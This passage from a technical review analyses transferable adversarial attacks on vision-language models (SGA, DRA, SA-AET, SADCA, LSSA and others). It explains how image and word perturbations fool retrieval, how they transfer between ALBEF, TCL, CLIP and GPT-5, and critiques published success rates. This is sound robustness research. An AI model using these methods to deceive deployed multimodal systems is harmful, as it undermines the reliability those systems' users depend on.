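Coordination on the surrogate doesn't carry over to other models. When Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on ALBEF and tested them on the transformer version of CLIP, Co-Attack succeeded in 23.60% of searches for a caption and the independent attack in 31.17%. Most of this difference comes from the word substitutions. Altering only the caption succeeded in 20.98% of searches with Co-Attack's substitution and 29.33% with plain BERT-Attack. Co-Attack picks the word that most disturbs ALBEF's multimodal encoder, while BERT-Attack in this comparison targeted the text encoder. CLIP has a text encoder but no multimodal encoder, so BERT-Attack's substitutions are more likely to affect it.

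### Why one caption is not enough

In text retrieval, the model succeeds if any one of an image's five correct captions ranks first. An attack that guides the image perturbation with a single caption can keep that caption from ranking first and still fail because another correct caption does.

Lu and colleagues used Co-Attack to perturb images on ALBEF, then tested them on TCL. In ALBEF, 80.6% of the perturbed images matched none of their five captions. In TCL, 50.50% of those images matched a correct caption that the attack hadn't used. Among images that no longer matched the caption it had used when tested in ALBEF, 40.51% didn't match that caption in TCL either, far above the attack's overall success rate of 15.21% on TCL.

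A two-dimensional example shows how pushing an image away from one caption can bring it closer to another. Take two correct captions at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The first coordinate stands for what they have in common, such as the dog, and the second for what differs between them. The attacker moves the image embedding by 0.1 (ignoring the rescaling to length one):

| Direction of the move | Change in score with first caption | Change in score with second caption |
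|---|---|---|
| Away from the first caption | −0.100 | +0.028 |
| Away from the sum of both | −0.060 | −0.060 |

The first move weakens the match with the first caption more, but it strengthens the match with the second. Moving away from the sum weakens both matches because it changes only the coordinate the captions share. This second move is also more likely to transfer to another model if that model represents the dog similarly but the differences in wording differently.

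### SGA step by step

SGA starts from an image and about five captions that describe it. In each caption, it replaces one word to minimize the cosine similarity between the caption's embedding and the original image's embedding. Because this changes the captions, only the starting set is strictly matched.

It then resizes the image to 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times its original size and adds a little random noise. All five versions still show what the captions describe. SGA computes a single perturbation that lowers the similarity of every version to every altered caption. With x′_s for the embedding of the altered image at scale s, and y′_i for the embedding of the i-th altered caption, both of length one, it minimises

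$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{s\in S}x'_s\cdot y'_i=\Big(\sum_{s\in S}x'_s\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M}y'_i\Big)$$

Finally, SGA chooses the replacement word again, this time to make the caption as dissimilar as possible to the altered image. SGA thus uses the text to guide the image perturbation and uses the image twice to guide the text perturbation.

The right-hand side of the formula shows that, under "set-level" guidance, the image perturbation depends only on the sum of the caption embeddings, so five captions act like one averaged caption. Averaging emphasizes what the captions share over what is peculiar to each. The loss also gives no extra weight to the caption closest to the image, even though that caption determines the search result, so a large drop in four scores can hide a small drop in the fifth. This may be why SGA reduced the problem it was meant to solve without removing it. Of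 the images that matched none of their captions in ALBEF, 28.91% still matched another correct caption in TCL.

Resizing has a similar effect on pixels. If four neighbouring pixels change by +2, −2, +2 and −2, the changes roughly average out when the image shrinks to half its size, so they have little effect on the smaller version. The optimisation therefore tends to produce changes that survive at several scales.

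### How much the captions and scales contribute

Lu and colleagues varied the number of scales and captions separately, with ALBEF as the surrogate and TCL as the target. These are attack success rates at R@1 on Flickr30K:

| Version of SGA | Finding a caption | Finding an image |
|---|---|---|
| Original size only | 34.04 | 44.12 |
| Three scales | 44.57 | 54.55 |
| Five scales | 45.94 | 55.21 |
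| Seven scales | 44.15 | 55.10 |
| One caption | 40.04 | 51.14 |
| Two captions | 45.52 | 54.69 |
| Five captions | 45.94 | 55.21 |

In the search for captions, the scales add about 12 points and the captions add about 6. Nearly all of the gain from captions comes from adding the second one. This fits the algebra, because averaging two captions already removes much of what is specific to each.

Even when it uses the image only at its original size, SGA reaches 34.04%, more than twice Co-Attack's 15.21%. Resizing therefore explains less than half of the difference between the two attacks. The rest must come from the extra captions, the final text step and the loss, but the ablation doesn't separate their effects. SGA's loss acts on the separate image and text embeddings instead of the multimodal encoder's output.

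The order of the steps hardly matters. Starting with the image and changing it again at the end gave a rate of 45.84%, compared with 45.42% for the usual order in the same test. Adding another round on image and text raised the rate to 48.37% but doubled the computation.

Altering the image and the text together is especially effective against TCL. SGA's success rate was 21.18% with altered images and original captions, 12.64% with altered captions and original images, and 45.42% with both altered. The separate rates add up to only 33.82%, so for many pairs neither change is enough alone, but the two together push the right answer out of first place. Against the transformer version of CLIP, the combined rate was 33.38%, less than the sum of 10.92% for images and 27.24% for captions.

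### The stated gain of 9.78% to 30.21%

According to the abstract by Lu and colleagues, SGA improves the success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL by between 9.78% and 30.21%. Their results support only the upper figure for TCL, which is the difference in percentage points between SGA's 45.42% and Co-Attack's 15.21%. The lower figure matches the gain on the transformer version of CLIP, from 23.60% to 33.38%. For image retrieval with TCL, the gain is 25.76 points, so the range on TCL is about 26 to 30 points.

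Comparing SGA with Co-Attack also overstates SGA's advantage on CLIP, because Co-Attack is the weaker of the two earlier attacks there. Compared with independent perturbations, SGA gains only 2.21 points in finding captions and loses 1.07 in finding images when transferred from ALBEF to CLIP. From ALBEF to TCL, a fusion model of the same design, SGA still leads the independent attack by 22 to 28 points.

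### DRA: sampling between the original and the altered image

SGA computes every gradient at the current altered image or a resized copy of it. In *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024) suspected that this makes the perturbation depend too much on the surrogate model. Their attack, DRA, also computes gradients at images with weaker perturbations.

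At each step, DRA draws five random points from the triangle formed by the original image, the altered image from the previous step and the current altered image. Each point is a weighted average of the three images, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose a pixel has the values 100, 104 and 106 in the three images. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its value in the sampled image is 101.8. The sampled image shows the same scene with a fainter perturbation, so it still matches the original caption.

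DRA computes a perturbation step for each of the five samples and tries each step on the current image. It keeps the sample whose step moves the image furthest from the text. It then applies SGA's resizing to that sample and uses the combined gradient to determine the actual step. Using anywhere from three to seven samples gave similar results.

DRA also chooses the replacement word differently. SGA's last step uses only the final altered image, which was generated with the surrogate. DRA chooses a word that makes the caption dissimilar to all three corners of the final triangle, with a weight of 0.6 on the original image and 0.2 on each of the two altered images.

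These experiments used a pixel budget of 8/255, four times that of Lu and colleagues. With ALBEF as the surrogate, SGA's success rate against caption retrieval was 87.88% on TCL, nearly twice its rate at the smaller budget, but 36.69% on the transformer version of CLIP, only about three points higher than before. DRA raised these rates to 91.57% and 46.26%.

Much of the gain on CLIP appears to come from the new text step. When Gao and colleagues removed each component in turn, success on TCL fell more without the sampling, while success on CLIP fell more without the text step. Changing only the text weights also affected CLIP more than TCL. With weights of 0.2 on the original image and 0.8 on the altered ones, the attack succeeded in 41.96% of searches with the transformer version of CLIP, about four points below the result with the final weights. The difference on TCL was only one point.

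The image captioning test alters only the images, so it isolates the effect of the pixel changes. Gao and colleagues computed the altered images on ALBEF and had another model, BLIP, caption them. CIDEr, a score for similarity to human captions, fell from 133.3 on unaltered images to 91.4 under SGA and 88.3 under DRA. Sampling from the triangle therefore lowered the score by only 3.1 points beyond the 41.9-point drop under SGA.

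Giving the original image more weight also rewards words that describe it falsely, so the higher success rate on CLIP could partly come from captions that should no longer match the image.

### The semantic-aligned evolution triangle

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024) extended DRA into SA-AET in *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack*. They divided the triangle into six parts by which corners are nearest and second nearest, and sampled from one part at a time. Samples nearest the original image and second nearest the previous altered image transferred best, while those nearest the previous altered image and second nearest the current one transferred worst. SA-AET therefore samples only from the best part, where perturbations are faint.

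Jia and colleagues also change the loss. They argue that image embeddings contain much information unrelated to text, and that this information can distort the similarity score and make an attack too specific to the surrogate model. To remove it, they embed a collection of captions, find an orthonormal basis U for the space these embeddings span, and project both the image and text embeddings onto that space with the matrix P = UUᵀ.

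The success rates for finding a caption at R@1 were as follows, with ALBEF as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 87.88 | 36.69 | 39.59 |
| DRA | 91.57 | 46.26 | 49.55 |
| DRA with the projection | 94.84 | 49.08 | 53.51 |
| SA-AET | 96.42 | 55.71 | 57.22 |

The formula for the projection doesn't explain its gain. Let x be an image embedding and y a caption embedding that lies in the space of the collected captions. The projection removes from x only the part that is at a right angle to that space. This part contributes nothing to the dot product with y in the first place, so

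$$(Px)\cdot(Py)=x\cdot y$$

The score and its gradient stay the same. The projection may not remove anything either. Jia and colleagues used 40% of the captions in the Flickr30K test data. With the usual test set of 5,000 captions, that is 2,000 vectors, which is normally enough to span all 256 dimensions of ALBEF's common space.

The gain must then come from a step that the formula leaves out. The attack might drop the weaker directions of the caption space, or rescale the projected vectors to length one. Rescaling would matter because content found only in the image could no longer lower the score by diluting the shared part, so the attack would have to change what the image and the caption share.

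The projection also gives the attacker an advantage, because its captions come from the collection that the target model later searches. An attacker would rarely know this collection, although using only a tenth of it worked almost as well. The text weights raise a similar concern, because Gao and colleagues chose them by how well they worked against the same target models that appear in the results.

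Jia and colleagues support the triangle with a theorem as well. It builds on an earlier finding that perturbations transfer better when the effect of changing one pixel depends less on the changes to others. After t steps, the theorem expresses this dependence through two constants, A and B, and it assigns the triangle a lower value than SGA. The paper treats SGA as the special case in which every sample is the current image. For that case, the formula for the triangle gives

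$$A(t+1)^2+B(t^3-t)$$

while the formula for SGA gives

$$At^2+B(t^3-t^2)$$

Both describe the same attack, so they should agree. The theorem as printed can't support the comparison, so the evidence for the triangle comes from the experiments.

### CMI-Attack: substitute words from embeddings

The attacks described so far take their substitute words from BERT. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether words from another source make attacks transfer better. Within both Co-Attack and SGA, they compared synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, predictions from a BERT-style masked language model, and neighbours in GloVe, a published table of word vectors where words used in similar contexts lie close together. Attacks using GloVe neighbours transferred best when ALBEF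 was the surrogate.

CMI-Attack follows from this result. If the word to be replaced is in GloVe, every word with a similar enough vector becomes a candidate. If not, the attack masks the word and uses the language model to predict substitutes. CMI-Attack also keeps the image gradients from its word search. These gradients show how pixel changes would worsen the image's match with each altered text, and the attack uses them to perturb both the image and the text. Adding these gradients to Co-Attack and SGA raised the transfer rates of both.

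Fu and colleagues report gains of 8.11% to 16.75% over the best earlier attacks when perturbations computed on ALBEF are transferred to TCL and the two versions of CLIP. They say GloVe has an advantage because word-level substitution ignores the image's influence on the text. But GloVe's vectors come from text alone, so the image can influence the choice among candidate words but not which words become candidates.

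A simpler explanation is that GloVe allows larger changes of meaning. "Dog" and "cat" occur in similar contexts, so they are neighbours in GloVe, but a caption with the wrong animal is false. A synonym from WordNet would more often keep the caption true. WordNet's weaker transfer could therefore mean that it is a fairer test.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later attacks keep most of these ideas, but pushing the image away from its own captions is now only part of their objective. SADCA (2026) and the method of Pei and colleagues (2026), which builds on SA-AET, both add a pull towards false examples. SADCA also uses five alternating rounds, extending what Lu and colleagues found with one extra round.

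The enlarged crops in MAA (2025) show less of the scene than SGA's resized views, so some no longer match the caption. For example, a crop that contains only the grass doesn't fit "a dog on the grass". MAA's transfer still depended mostly on these crops, so variety among the views may matter more than how exactly each view fits the caption.

### TMM's objection to these designs

Wang and colleagues object that Co-Attack and SGA neglect the differences between image and text, which is correct as a description of the losses. Co-Attack, SGA, DRA and SA-AET have no loss term that specifically adds modality-discrepancy features. But optimizing these losses could still add such features, because diluting the content an image shares with its caption is one way to lower the cosine similarity between them.

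Whether leaving out modality-discrepancy features weakens an attack depends on the target. When SA-AET transfers from ALBEF to TCL with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it succeeds in 96.42% of searches, so adding these features could raise its success rate by less than four points. On the two versions of CLIP, there is room for an increase of more than 40 points. The re-run by Yu and colleagues at the same budget fits this pattern, since TMM, which uses these features, beat SGA on CLIP but not on TCL. But TMM also chooses words and distributes pixel changes differently, so its lead on CLIP may not come from the added features.

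SA-AET's projection could be a more direct test. If the attack rescales the projected vectors, its objective does not reward adding content that only the image has, which is the opposite of TMM's aim. The projection raised transfer by about 3 points on TCL and on the transformer version of CLIP, and by 4 on the convolutional version. If rescaling is the reason, ignoring modality-discrepancy features helped the attack transfer.

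## Why perturbations transfer from one model to another

ALBEF and TCL have the same architecture, but an image that fools one usually doesn't fool the other. Lu and colleagues used Co-Attack to perturb images against the output of ALBEF's multimodal encoder, leaving the captions unchanged. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, ALBEF failed in 75.50% of the caption searches it had previously got right, while TCL failed in 4.64% of those it had got right. Attacking ALBEF's separate image embedding gave a similar drop between the two models, so targeting the multimodal encoder doesn't explain the poor transfer.

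Attacks can overcome this obstacle, however. When Li and colleagues compared their SADCA attack with earlier ones at a perturbation budget of 8/255, SGA, one of the earlier attacks, fooled the TCL model in 87.88% of searches.

### Five explanations and their predictions

Researchers have proposed or assumed several reasons why a perturbation works on a model it wasn't computed on. Each reason leads to a different prediction:

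| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Models attend to the same image regions | Perturbing those regions transfers better than perturbing random regions at the same budget |
| Models share features that link images to language | Weakening what several captions have in common transfers better than weakening the match with one caption |
| Attacks overfit the surrogate | More optimisation can reduce transfer, and varying the inputs prevents this |
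| Models have similar architectures or training data | Transfer is highest between the most similar models |
| Models have modality gaps of similar form | Moving an image along the surrogate's gap also moves it along the target's gap |

An attack overfits when its perturbation relies on properties of the surrogate that other models lack. The explanations for transfer are compatible, and some experiments support more than one of them.

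### Word changes work whatever the surrogate

Most published transfer rates are for attacks that alter both the pixels and a word. These two changes behave so differently that the explanations can only be tested on the pixel changes. Lu and colleagues report the following attack success rates, in percent, for BERT-Attack, which changes one word and leaves the image unchanged. The rates are for text retrieval at R@1 on Flickr30K.

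| Surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 11.57 | 12.64 | 29.33 | 32.69 |
| TCL | 11.89 | 14.54 | 29.69 | 33.46 |
| CLIP, transformer | 9.59 | 11.80 | 28.34 | 30.40 |
| CLIP, convolutional | 8.86 | 12.33 | 27.12 | 30.40 |

Within each column, the rates differ by about three points at most. Whether a changed word succeeds therefore depends almost entirely on the target model, and even ALBEF is no more vulnerable to words chosen on ALBEF than to words chosen on TCL.

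Both versions of CLIP are easier to fool, probably because they are weaker at this task even on unaltered inputs. The published percentages are consistent with 815 correct searches out of 1,000 for the transformer version and 783 for the convolutional version, compared with 959 for ALBEF. A model that makes more mistakes probably also ranks many correct captions first by only a small margin.

The results differ for pixel perturbations. These success rates are for plain PGD, which changes only the image. Lu and colleagues reported the rates for the smaller perturbation budget, and Li and colleagues reported those for the larger one.

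| Surrogate and target | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF to TCL | 3.06 | 24.03 |
| TCL to ALBEF | 6.15 | 35.77 |
| CLIP, transformer to convolutional | 5.36 | 13.03 |
| CLIP, convolutional to transformer | 1.10 | 5.40 |
| ALBEF to CLIP, transformer | 8.96 | 10.67 |
| ALBEF to CLIP, convolutional | 10.34 | 14.05 |
| CLIP, transformer to ALBEF | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| CLIP, convolutional to ALBEF | 2.09 | 2.29 |

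Quadrupling the budget helps most between ALBEF and TCL, less between the two versions of CLIP, and least between the two families. One would expect this order if similarity between models drives transfer.

Attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP at a perturbation limit of 2/255 have such similar success rates that the perturbations themselves may not be causing CLIP's failures. Lu and colleagues attacked ALBEF's image representation in five ways, with success rates on ALBEF ranging from 30.76% to 75.50%. On the convolutional CLIP, all five had success rates between 9.83% and 10.34%. Five versions computed on TCL had success rates between 9.07% and 10.34% on the same CLIP model.

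Resizing may explain the 10%. Lu and colleagues shrank adversarial images made on ALBEF or TCL from 384 by 384 pixels to 224 by 224 before passing them to CLIP, and shrinking alone could make CLIP fail searches it had barely got right. Repeating the test with random noise of the same magnitude, resized in the same way, would show how much of the 10% is transfer.

### The main attacks compared at one budget

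Li and colleagues provide the broadest comparison under fixed conditions. All attacks in the next table use Flickr30K, a pixel budget of 8/255 and one changed word, except that PGD changes only pixels and BERT-Attack changes only one word. The figures are success rates for text retrieval at R@1. The last column shows the hours needed to generate the altered inputs with ALBEF as the surrogate.

| Attack | ALBEF to TCL | ALBEF to CLIP, transformer | CLIP, transformer to ALBEF | CLIP, convolutional to ALBEF | Hours |
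|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 24.03 | 10.67 | 3.13 | 2.29 | – |
| BERT-Attack | 12.64 | 29.33 | 9.59 | 9.86 | – |
| Co-Attack | 39.52 | 29.82 | 8.55 | 10.53 | – |
| SGA | 87.88 | 36.69 | 22.42 | 15.64 | 0.83 |
| DRA | 91.57 | 46.26 | 27.84 | 19.50 | 1.57 |
| SA-AET | 96.42 | 55.58 | 36.60 | 23.98 | 2.12 |
| SADCA | 98.52 | 81.10 | 87.07 | 49.43 | 4.40 |

In attacks up to SA-AET, fusion models are much better surrogates than dual-encoder models. DRA succeeds in 91.57% of searches when transferred from ALBEF to TCL, but in only 19.50% from the convolutional CLIP to ALBEF. On MSCOCO, Li and colleagues found 88.81% and 41.40% for the same directions. The 41.40% figure overstates how well the pixels transfer, because changing a word and leaving the image alone already succeeds in 23.38% of those searches.

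SADCA's results show that fusion doesn't explain which models make good surrogates. SADCA fools ALBEF more often with the transformer version of CLIP as the surrogate than it fools that version of CLIP with ALBEF as the surrogate. Only the convolutional version of CLIP remains a poor surrogate. ALBEF, TCL and the transformer version of CLIP use the same type of image encoder, which divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, whereas the convolutional version doesn't use such patches.

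The convolutional CLIP is easy to fool even when the surrogate uses a transformer image encoder. SADCA succeeds in 85.44% of searches with ALBEF as the surrogate and in 97.90% with the transformer version of CLIP. A mismatch between image encoders therefore hurts transfer much less from transformer to convolutional models than in the reverse direction, and the convolutional CLIP's low accuracy before the attack may be part of the reason.

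### More optimisation helps only when the inputs vary

The best evidence for overfitting comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues. They ran SGA and SA-AET for 10 or 50 steps, with and without SIA, a technique from image classification that applies random transformations to separate blocks of the image.

| Version | SGA, ALBEF to TCL | SGA, CLIP transformer to ALBEF | SA-AET, ALBEF to TCL | SA-AET, CLIP transformer to ALBEF |
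|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 87.88 | 22.42 | 96.42 | 36.60 |
| 50 steps | 84.19 | 21.17 | 98.63 | 45.57 |
| 10 steps with SIA | 94.10 | 44.94 | 95.21 | 54.54 |
| 50 steps with SIA | 99.37 | 54.33 | 99.58 | 79.04 |

Adding 40 steps to SGA reduces transfer with its ordinary inputs but increases it when SIA varies them. SGA fools the surrogate in at least 99.8% of searches in every version shown, so greater strength on the surrogate can't explain the difference. SA-AET benefits from extra steps even without SIA, which also fits the explanation because SA-AET already varies its inputs by sampling images from a triangle.

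In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a competing explanation for why extra steps hurt transfer. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel moves a full step even where the gradient is nearly zero, which they argue makes attacks overshoot and oscillate. In their test on image classifiers, the transfer rate of a sign-based attack fell from 37.1% after 2 steps to 15.5% after 20. Their remedy keeps the ratio of each pixel's step size to its accumulated gradient from growing, and they report better transfer in image-text retrieval as well.

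Overshooting could contribute to SGA's loss at 50 steps, but it doesn't obviously explain why SIA turns the loss into a gain. Running SGA for 50 steps with shrinking step sizes and ordinary inputs would show how much of the loss comes from overshooting.

The choice of augmentation can affect transfer as much as the rest of the attack does. Li and colleagues kept SADCA's losses and alternating updates but replaced its image and text augmentation. When perturbations made on the transformer version of CLIP were tested on ALBEF, the success rate was 49.95% with random resizing and padding, 77.69% with SIA and 87.07% with SADCA's own augmentation.

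Neither SADCA nor SA-AET is clearly better when both use SIA and 50 steps. SA-AET leads by 79.04% to 77.69% when perturbations transfer from the transformer CLIP to ALBEF, and by 75.71% to 70.55% in the other direction. SADCA leads by 42.46% to 38.69% from the convolutional CLIP to ALBEF. Most of SADCA's large lead in the comparison at 8/255 therefore comes from augmentation and extra steps. SADCA still takes less time to run than SA-AET, which needs 11.08 hours with these additions.

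### Local shuffling and other ways to vary the inputs

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models via Local Shuffle* (Liu, Zhou and He, 2025) attributes weak transfer to overfitting in which SGA and similar attacks make each modality's perturbation depend too heavily on the other's.

The LSSA attack starts with the original captions instead. At each step, it makes 20 copies of the image. In each copy, it selects a block half as high and half as wide as the image, cuts it into four parts and shuffles them. It then averages the copies' gradients. To choose the replacement word, it gives half the weight to the original image and half to 20 images sampled near the altered one.

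Liu and colleagues also tested shuffling alone by adding it to SGA. The figures are success rates for text retrieval at R@1 on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate and a budget of 2/255.

| Attack | ALBEF (surrogate) | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 97.24 | 44.68 | 33.25 | 35.38 |
| SGA, shuffling the whole image | 91.97 | 48.26 | 34.87 | 38.85 |
| SGA, shuffling one block | 96.45 | 56.16 | 35.95 | 40.38 |
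| LSSA | 97.29 | 59.43 | 36.32 | 40.87 |

Shuffling the whole image lowers the attack's success rate on ALBEF by about five points but raises it on every other model. This is typical of reduced overfitting, since a weaker attack would do worse on every model. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they added momentum to Co-Attack, so that each step carried over part of the earlier gradients. The success rate fell from 77.16% to 64.86% on ALBEF and rose from 15.21% to 25.40% on TCL.

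Shuffling one block of an image transfers better than shuffling the whole image, so more variety isn't always better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the importance of spatial layout in retrieval. The optimisation probably needs images that differ from one another but still show what the captions describe.

It is less clear how much of LSSA's advantage comes from shuffling. Adding shuffling to SGA raises the success rate on TCL by 11.48 points, but removing it from the complete attack lowers the rate by only 4.69. Without shuffling, LSSA would therefore still be about ten points ahead of SGA. The original captions and the sampled images may explain this lead, but so may momentum, which LSSA uses and SGA doesn't. Liu and colleagues chose the weight for the original image by measuring success on TCL, so the result on that model is slightly inflated.

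Other recent attacks start from the same diagnosis. *Transform to Transfer* (CVPR 2026) criticises attacks for using a few fixed transformations. Its attack, TTA, learns which combinations of transformations give the most varied inputs. It also uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path between two images rather than computing it at one point. The paper reports better results than earlier attacks across different architectures. Because TTA maximises variety, it needs some way to keep images consistent with their captions, which fully shuffled images no longer fit as well.

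In *GLEAM*, Liu, Ouyang and Cui (2025) attribute poor transfer to both insufficient augmentation and damage to the scene's overall structure, which is consistent with the difference between local and global shuffling. Yu and colleagues call it "surrogate-specific bias" when optimisation follows the surrogate's responses more than the input's content. Their DeBias-Attack maintains two perturbations to correct the direction of the attack.

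### Similar architecture or similar training?

ALBEF and TCL share an architecture and most of their training data, so we can't tell from the high transfer between them which similarity matters. The transformer version of CLIP allows a better comparison because it has the same training data and contrastive loss as the convolutional version, but the same type of image encoder as ALBEF. The next table uses Li and colleagues' rates for attacks on the transformer version, with either convolutional CLIP or ALBEF as the surrogate, at a budget of 8/255.

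| Attack | Surrogate with the same training: convolutional CLIP | Surrogate with the same type of image encoder: ALBEF |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (word only) | 27.12 | 29.33 |
| SGA | 39.92 | 36.69 |
| DRA | 48.47 | 46.26 |
| SA-AET | 54.11 | 55.58 |
| SADCA | 77.18 | 81.10 |

The two surrogates are almost equally good. Similar training and similar encoders may help transfer about equally, or neither may matter much once the attack varies its inputs. Four models are too few to tell which explanation is right. A proper test would compare models with the same architecture trained on different data, and models with different architectures trained on the same data.

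Differences in image size make the families harder to compare. When Lu and colleagues moved images from CLIP to ALBEF, they enlarged them from 224 to 384 pixels per side. A pattern that fits one 16-pixel patch in CLIP then covers about 27 pixels and straddles several patches in ALBEF. This mismatch may partly explain why attacks transfer weakly from CLIP, and why attacks that optimise over several image sizes or crops succeed.

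Two models can even share a component. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoGA* that the overall design of many large models is secret, but their encoders are publicly available. CoGA attacks those encoders directly. If a target contains the same encoder the attacker used to compute the perturbation, a high success rate doesn't show that perturbations transfer between independently trained models.

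### Attention, shared features and the modality gap

TMM relies on models attending to the same regions, but the attention maps in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* cast doubt on this. Liu and colleagues found that the effect of shuffling only one corner of the image depended on the corner and the target model, and they suggest that the models attend to different regions. Comparing TMM with an attack that perturbs random regions of equal size would test the claim, provided both use the same perturbation budget in every region.

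There is better evidence that perturbations transfer because models share features that link image and language. Lu and colleagues ranked all captions for images perturbed on ALBEF. After Co-Attack, which uses a single caption to guide the image perturbation, the correct captions had fallen to ranks ranging from about 600 to about 2,400.

The damage that SGA does with several captions transfers more reliably than Co-Attack's. Among images that no longer matched a particular caption in ALBEF, 54.38% also failed to match it in TCL under SGA, compared with 40.51% under Co-Attack. This suggests that SGA disturbs content both models use, but reduced overfitting would also explain the result, since extra captions make the inputs more varied. Testing SGA with five captions that describe different parts of the scene could separate the two explanations, because the captions would be varied but share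 little content.

The modality gap is the least tested explanation for transfer. Nearly all dual-encoder models have a gap, but its direction differs from model to model because each model has its own coordinates and, as Liang and colleagues found, different random initial weights put the embeddings in different cones. For the gap to explain transfer, a pixel change that moves an image along CLIP's gap would also have to move it along ALBEF's, and none of the transfer experiments measured this.

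PGD perturbations transferred from ALBEF to TCL at 2/255 succeed more often in image retrieval (6.79%) than in text retrieval (3.06%). The modality gap could explain this difference, because pushing a single image outwards harms it mainly as a candidate, which is its role in image retrieval. But the difference is weak evidence for that explanation, since image retrieval is harder even before an attack and PGD shows the same difference on ALBEF itself. Measuring how far each altered image moves along the gap in both models would be more informative than comparing success rates.

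### TMM in other researchers' experiments

When Yu and colleagues re-ran the comparison, TMM's advantage over SGA held on CLIP but not on TCL. This is evidence against the explanation that TMM's perturbations transfer because models share cross-attention.

Other comparisons leave TMM out. Li and colleagues cite it but compare SADCA only with PGD, BERT-Attack, Co-Attack, SGA, DRA and SA-AET. The last baseline in the comparisons for LSSA and in *Feedback-based Modal Mutual Search for Attacking Vision-Language Pre-training Models* is SGA. Wu and colleagues describe TMM but don't test it. None of these papers directly compares TMM with SADCA or LSSA under equal conditions.

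TMM's published average gain of 20.47% can't stand in for such a comparison, because the papers on newer attacks use different baselines.

### Why published success rates are hard to compare

The pixel budget has the largest effect on the transfer rate. Lu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues independently used SGA to transfer attacks from ALBEF to TCL at 2/255, and their rates differ by less than a percentage point. Raising the budget to 8/255 nearly doubles the rate. Budgets can also vary within a single paper. Gao and colleagues used 8/255 on Flickr30K, but the rates they list for SGA on MSCOCO match those that Lu and colleagues obtained at 2/255.

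SADCA also uses more computation than SGA. Its default setting runs 50 image steps rather than 10, and it takes more than five times as long. Li and colleagues also test versions of SGA and SA-AET with 50 steps and SIA, which show how much of the difference in results remains when the older attacks are given similar computation.

R@1 also makes attacks look more damaging than they may be in practice. From ALBEF to the transformer version of CLIP, SGA succeeds in 36.69% of searches at R@1 but 12.40% at R@10, while SADCA succeeds in 81.10% and 55.08%. Lu and colleagues found that changing a word alone succeeds in 29.33% at R@1 and only 6.30% at R@10, so rates at R@10 show more clearly how much the pixel changes contribute.

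The captioning test, in which BLIP describes images perturbed on ALBEF, avoids the problem of altered text altogether. The CIDEr score for unaltered images is 133.3, and lower scores mean a more effective attack:

| Attack | CIDEr at 2/255 | CIDEr at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 125.5 | – |
| SGA | 116.0 | 91.4 |
| LSSA | 108.7 | – |
| DRA | – | 88.3 |
| SA-AET | – | 65.7 |
| SADCA | – | 50.3 |

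The newer attacks still do better here, so their pixel perturbations do transfer better, at least to BLIP. Attacks have to be compared at the same perturbation budget, because SGA at 8/255 beats LSSA at 2/255 by a wide margin in the table.

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from attacks on ALBEF, TCL and CLIP, which date from 2021 and 2022. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) adds newer targets, including Qwen2.5-VL and smaller versions of GPT-5, and tests perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. Li and colleagues include GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 among their targets.

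Tests on such models need a suitable measure of success. Li and colleagues give a model the altered image and ask whether it depicts what the altered caption says, counting "no" as a success for the attack. But "no" is the right answer if the replaced word has made the caption false, so a model that checks captions against images more carefully could appear more vulnerable. SGA's success rate is 17.60% on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, but 50.65% on GPT-5. GPT-5 also rejects 23.88% of the unaltered captions, while LLaVA-1.5 rejects only 3.46%.

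SADCA raises the rate on GPT-5 to 78.61%, but we can't tell from the combined figure whether the pixels or the words are responsible. Liu and colleagues used a similar question on four older models, and Co-Attack, SGA and LSSA came within about two points of each other on each one. On MiniGPT-4, for example, the rates were 25.80%, 25.54% and 27.56%. The same three attacks differ much more on TCL, with rates of 15.21%, 44.68% and 59.43%. The most likely reason is that the changed words, which all three attacks use, cause most of the "no" answers. Asking about the altered image with the original caption would isolate the effect of the pixels.

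Some published figures are also wrong. In the MSCOCO results of Li and colleagues, seven of the eight rates for Co-Attack with TCL as the surrogate are identical to those for Flickr30K. The two data sets have different images and captions, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and any comparison with Co-Attack in that row is unreliable.

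## Attacks that aim at a chosen wrong meaning

In the usual Flickr30K test, 4,995 of the 5,000 captions are wrong for any given image, and an untargeted attack succeeds if any of them ranks first. A targeted attack succeeds only if a caption with the chosen meaning ranks first. Pushing an image away from its own captions doesn't achieve this, because it doesn't control which captions the image moves toward.

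Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, ran both kinds of attack on four open models that describe images in words. Each test used a source image, which the attack altered, and a target image with the meaning it aimed for. A judge model then compared descriptions. A targeted attack succeeded if the description of the altered image scored above 0.5 for similarity to that of the target image, and an untargeted one if it scored below 0.5 for similarity to that of the source. These are the average success rates in percent for the new attack, MPCAttack, and two earlier ones:

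| Attack | ImageNet, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | Flickr30K, targeted | Flickr30K, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 0.18 | 12.55 | 1.87 | 25.28 |
| FOA-Attack | 48.60 | 79.80 | 15.41 | 44.98 |
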